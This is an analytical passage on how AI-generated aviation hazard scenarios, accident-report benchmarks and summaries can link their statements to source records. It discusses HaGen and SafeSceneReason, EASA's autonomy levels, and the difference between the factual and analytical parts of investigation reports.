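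*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the coded fields, the narrative and the paper's own retelling disagree. The coded fields describe a cargo flight that was climbing. In the narrative, the crew were approaching an airport when they received a warning about the slats, movable surfaces at the front of the wing. They briefed the flight attendants, made an announcement to the passengers and landed. The paper's retelling describes an aircraft gaining speed while the pilot tried to reduce power, which appears nowhere in the narrative.

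The example may mix two reports, or someone may have entered the wrong codes. It has no report number, so readers can't easily compare it with the public record. Even with the number, if the record had the same conflict, nobody could go back to the original to settle it.

#### Facts and analysis

Official investigations leave more records. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out a standard structure for accident reports, with sections for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The investigations aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

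Separating facts from analysis lets readers accept the evidence but question the explanation. It also makes revision easier, because a new theory about the cause needn't change the record of what the instruments showed. The separation also matters in US lawsuits for damages, where lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, with its finding of probable cause, as evidence, but a court can admit the investigators' factual reports.

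An AI summary can easily blur this distinction. In the slat example, the narrative mentions two earlier maintenance-log entries about the same problem. A summary can state that the pilot reported these entries. But "Poor maintenance caused the emergency" is analysis, and it would need evidence of what the mechanics did and why the warning appeared. A link to the log entries would look persuasive but wouldn't support that claim.

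A link to an official report could include the section name as well as the page and sentence. Readers would then see whether a statement about the cause comes from the investigators' analysis or from a witness quoted in the factual part.

### Links that show resemblance

Mascia and colleagues use the word "traceable" in a different sense. Their system, HaGen, invents possible hazards for safety analysts to consider:

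1. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew diverting to another airport.
2. Software gives an LLM a list of possible factors, such as weather and flight phase, and the permitted values for each.
3. In the version the team selected, the LLM also receives three real ASRS reports with the same outcome.
4. The LLM picks a combination of factors and writes a narrative from the point of view of someone involved.
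5. Software compares the result with 1,993 other reports and links it to the most similar ones.

The team withheld those 1,993 reports from the examples given to the LLM. This makes the test of realism fairer, but it also means that the links can't lead to the three reports in the prompt, the ones most likely to have influenced the text. A linked report may describe a similar event involving another crew, but it isn't the source of the scenario, because the scenario never happened.

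The resemblance can also be loose. The team measured it with the Jaccard distance:

```
distance = 1 − (factors in both) / (factors in either)
```

A distance of 0 means a scenario and a report have identical factors, and 1 means they share none. For the selected version, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance to the closest report was 0.54. If each has 13 factors, that corresponds to about 8 in common. Thirteen percent of the outputs were invalid, for instance because they had the wrong outcome. A second version, HaGen+, avoids invalid factors by having a different algorithm choose the factors before the LLM writes the narrative.

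Each scenario also gets a plausibility score, which depends on whether its factors have occurred together with the outcome before. One precedent counts as much as a thousand, so the score isn't a probability. The paper presents two formulas for the score as equivalent. But if icing and darkness have each preceded an emergency landing, but never both at once, one formula gives 1 and the other gives 0.67. An analyst would need to know which one the software uses.

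HaGen can still help an analyst who wants ideas, because the analyst can read the similar reports and judge whether the scenario is realistic. The team stresses that experts must review every output, but no expert has rated the scenarios yet. A hazard could be real even if it resembles no earlier report, and ASRS contains few catastrophic accidents because people can report only what they noticed and survived.

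A generated narrative could do harm if someone copied it into a collection of real reports, because it has the same fields and style and a later summary could cite it as an actual event. CIOMS's advice to label AI-generated data would be just as useful here. The label should stay with the text when it is copied, and the links should read "similar report", not "source".

### Keeping accident evidence linked to its page

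*SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to source tracing. It presents a test of how well AI models understand industrial hazards. Part of the test uses investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and by FACE, a federal programme that studies deaths at work. Software extracts the text, figures and captions from each report and records which page they came from. An AI pipeline then writes questions from this evidence, and each question is stored with its sources and the results of its checks.

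The pipeline also labels each piece of evidence as visible in the figure, visible but needing explanation from the text, or available only in the text. For example, a photograph might show a worker beside an open machine, while the text on the same page states that nobody had disconnected the power. A summary that cited the photograph for the statement about the power would be wrong, and a page number alone wouldn't reveal the error.

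A separate part of the project uses a similarly cautious rule to identify missing safety equipment in workplace photographs. The software records a helmet as missing only if the worker's head is visible and clearly bare. If something blocks the view, the software records "unknown". Accident summaries could use the same rule for statements such as "the worker wore no helmet".

On 1,000 test questions, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 88.7% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 74.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with only 9 billion parameters, rose from 37.4% to 89.0% after training on the project's questions and reasoning steps. That gain may partly come from the model learning how the pipeline writes questions. The scores also don't measure citation accuracy, so a model could get credit for choosing the right option without finding the right page.

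HaGen and SafeSceneReason don't summarise accident files. Of the systems described so far, Microsoft's software for industrial shift logs comes closest, since it links each conclusion to log entries. But shift logs are much shorter and more uniform than investigation files. Anyone who wants sentence-level links for accident reports would have to adapt methods from medicine and test them on those reports.

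### What aviation regulators ask of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies machine-learning systems by their autonomy. Mascia and colleagues place HaGen at Level 1A, the lowest level, where the software helps a person explore information but the person makes every decision. A tool that only summarises accident reports for an analyst would probably also be Level 1A.

A low level doesn't amount to approval, and Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that formal acceptance of HaGen would require trials in real certification projects and a clear definition of the conditions under which it works. Someone would also have to monitor it for hallucinations and changes in performance over time. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Both agencies focus mainly on AI in aircraft and flight operations, so they give little specific guidance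 on linking summaries to accident records.

### Drug safety and accident reporting compared

| | Drug safety | Voluntary aviation reports | Official accident investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | Company staff, then regulators' inspectors | NASA's analysts, mainly by asking the reporter | Investigators, with comments from the countries involved |
| Against what | The reporter's own words and any follow-up | The original report, before its destruction | Wreckage, recorders, interviews and documents |
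| What remains for inspection | The original, every version of the case and the audit trail | The de-identified report | The final report, and often a file of factual evidence |
| What an AI summary can link to | Usually the original, subject to privacy limits | The de-identified report | The final report and any evidence the reader may see |

Drug safety has the strongest record-keeping rules, so an inspector can usually reconstruct how a case changed. But cases keep changing as new information arrives, which makes a warning about newer versions especially useful here. In the invented example, a blood test showing that the patient didn't bleed would make a summary written the day before out of date.

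Accident investigators are better than drug-safety staff at separating evidence from explanation. Drug-safety staff can do the same, because the E2B format for case reports has separate fields for the narrative, the reporter's comments and the company's comments. An AI tool that merges these fields might write "apixaban caused a bleed" and link to the whole case. If it kept them separate, it could write "The GP suspected a bleed [ER-01:s2]" and give the company's opinion in another sentence with its own link.
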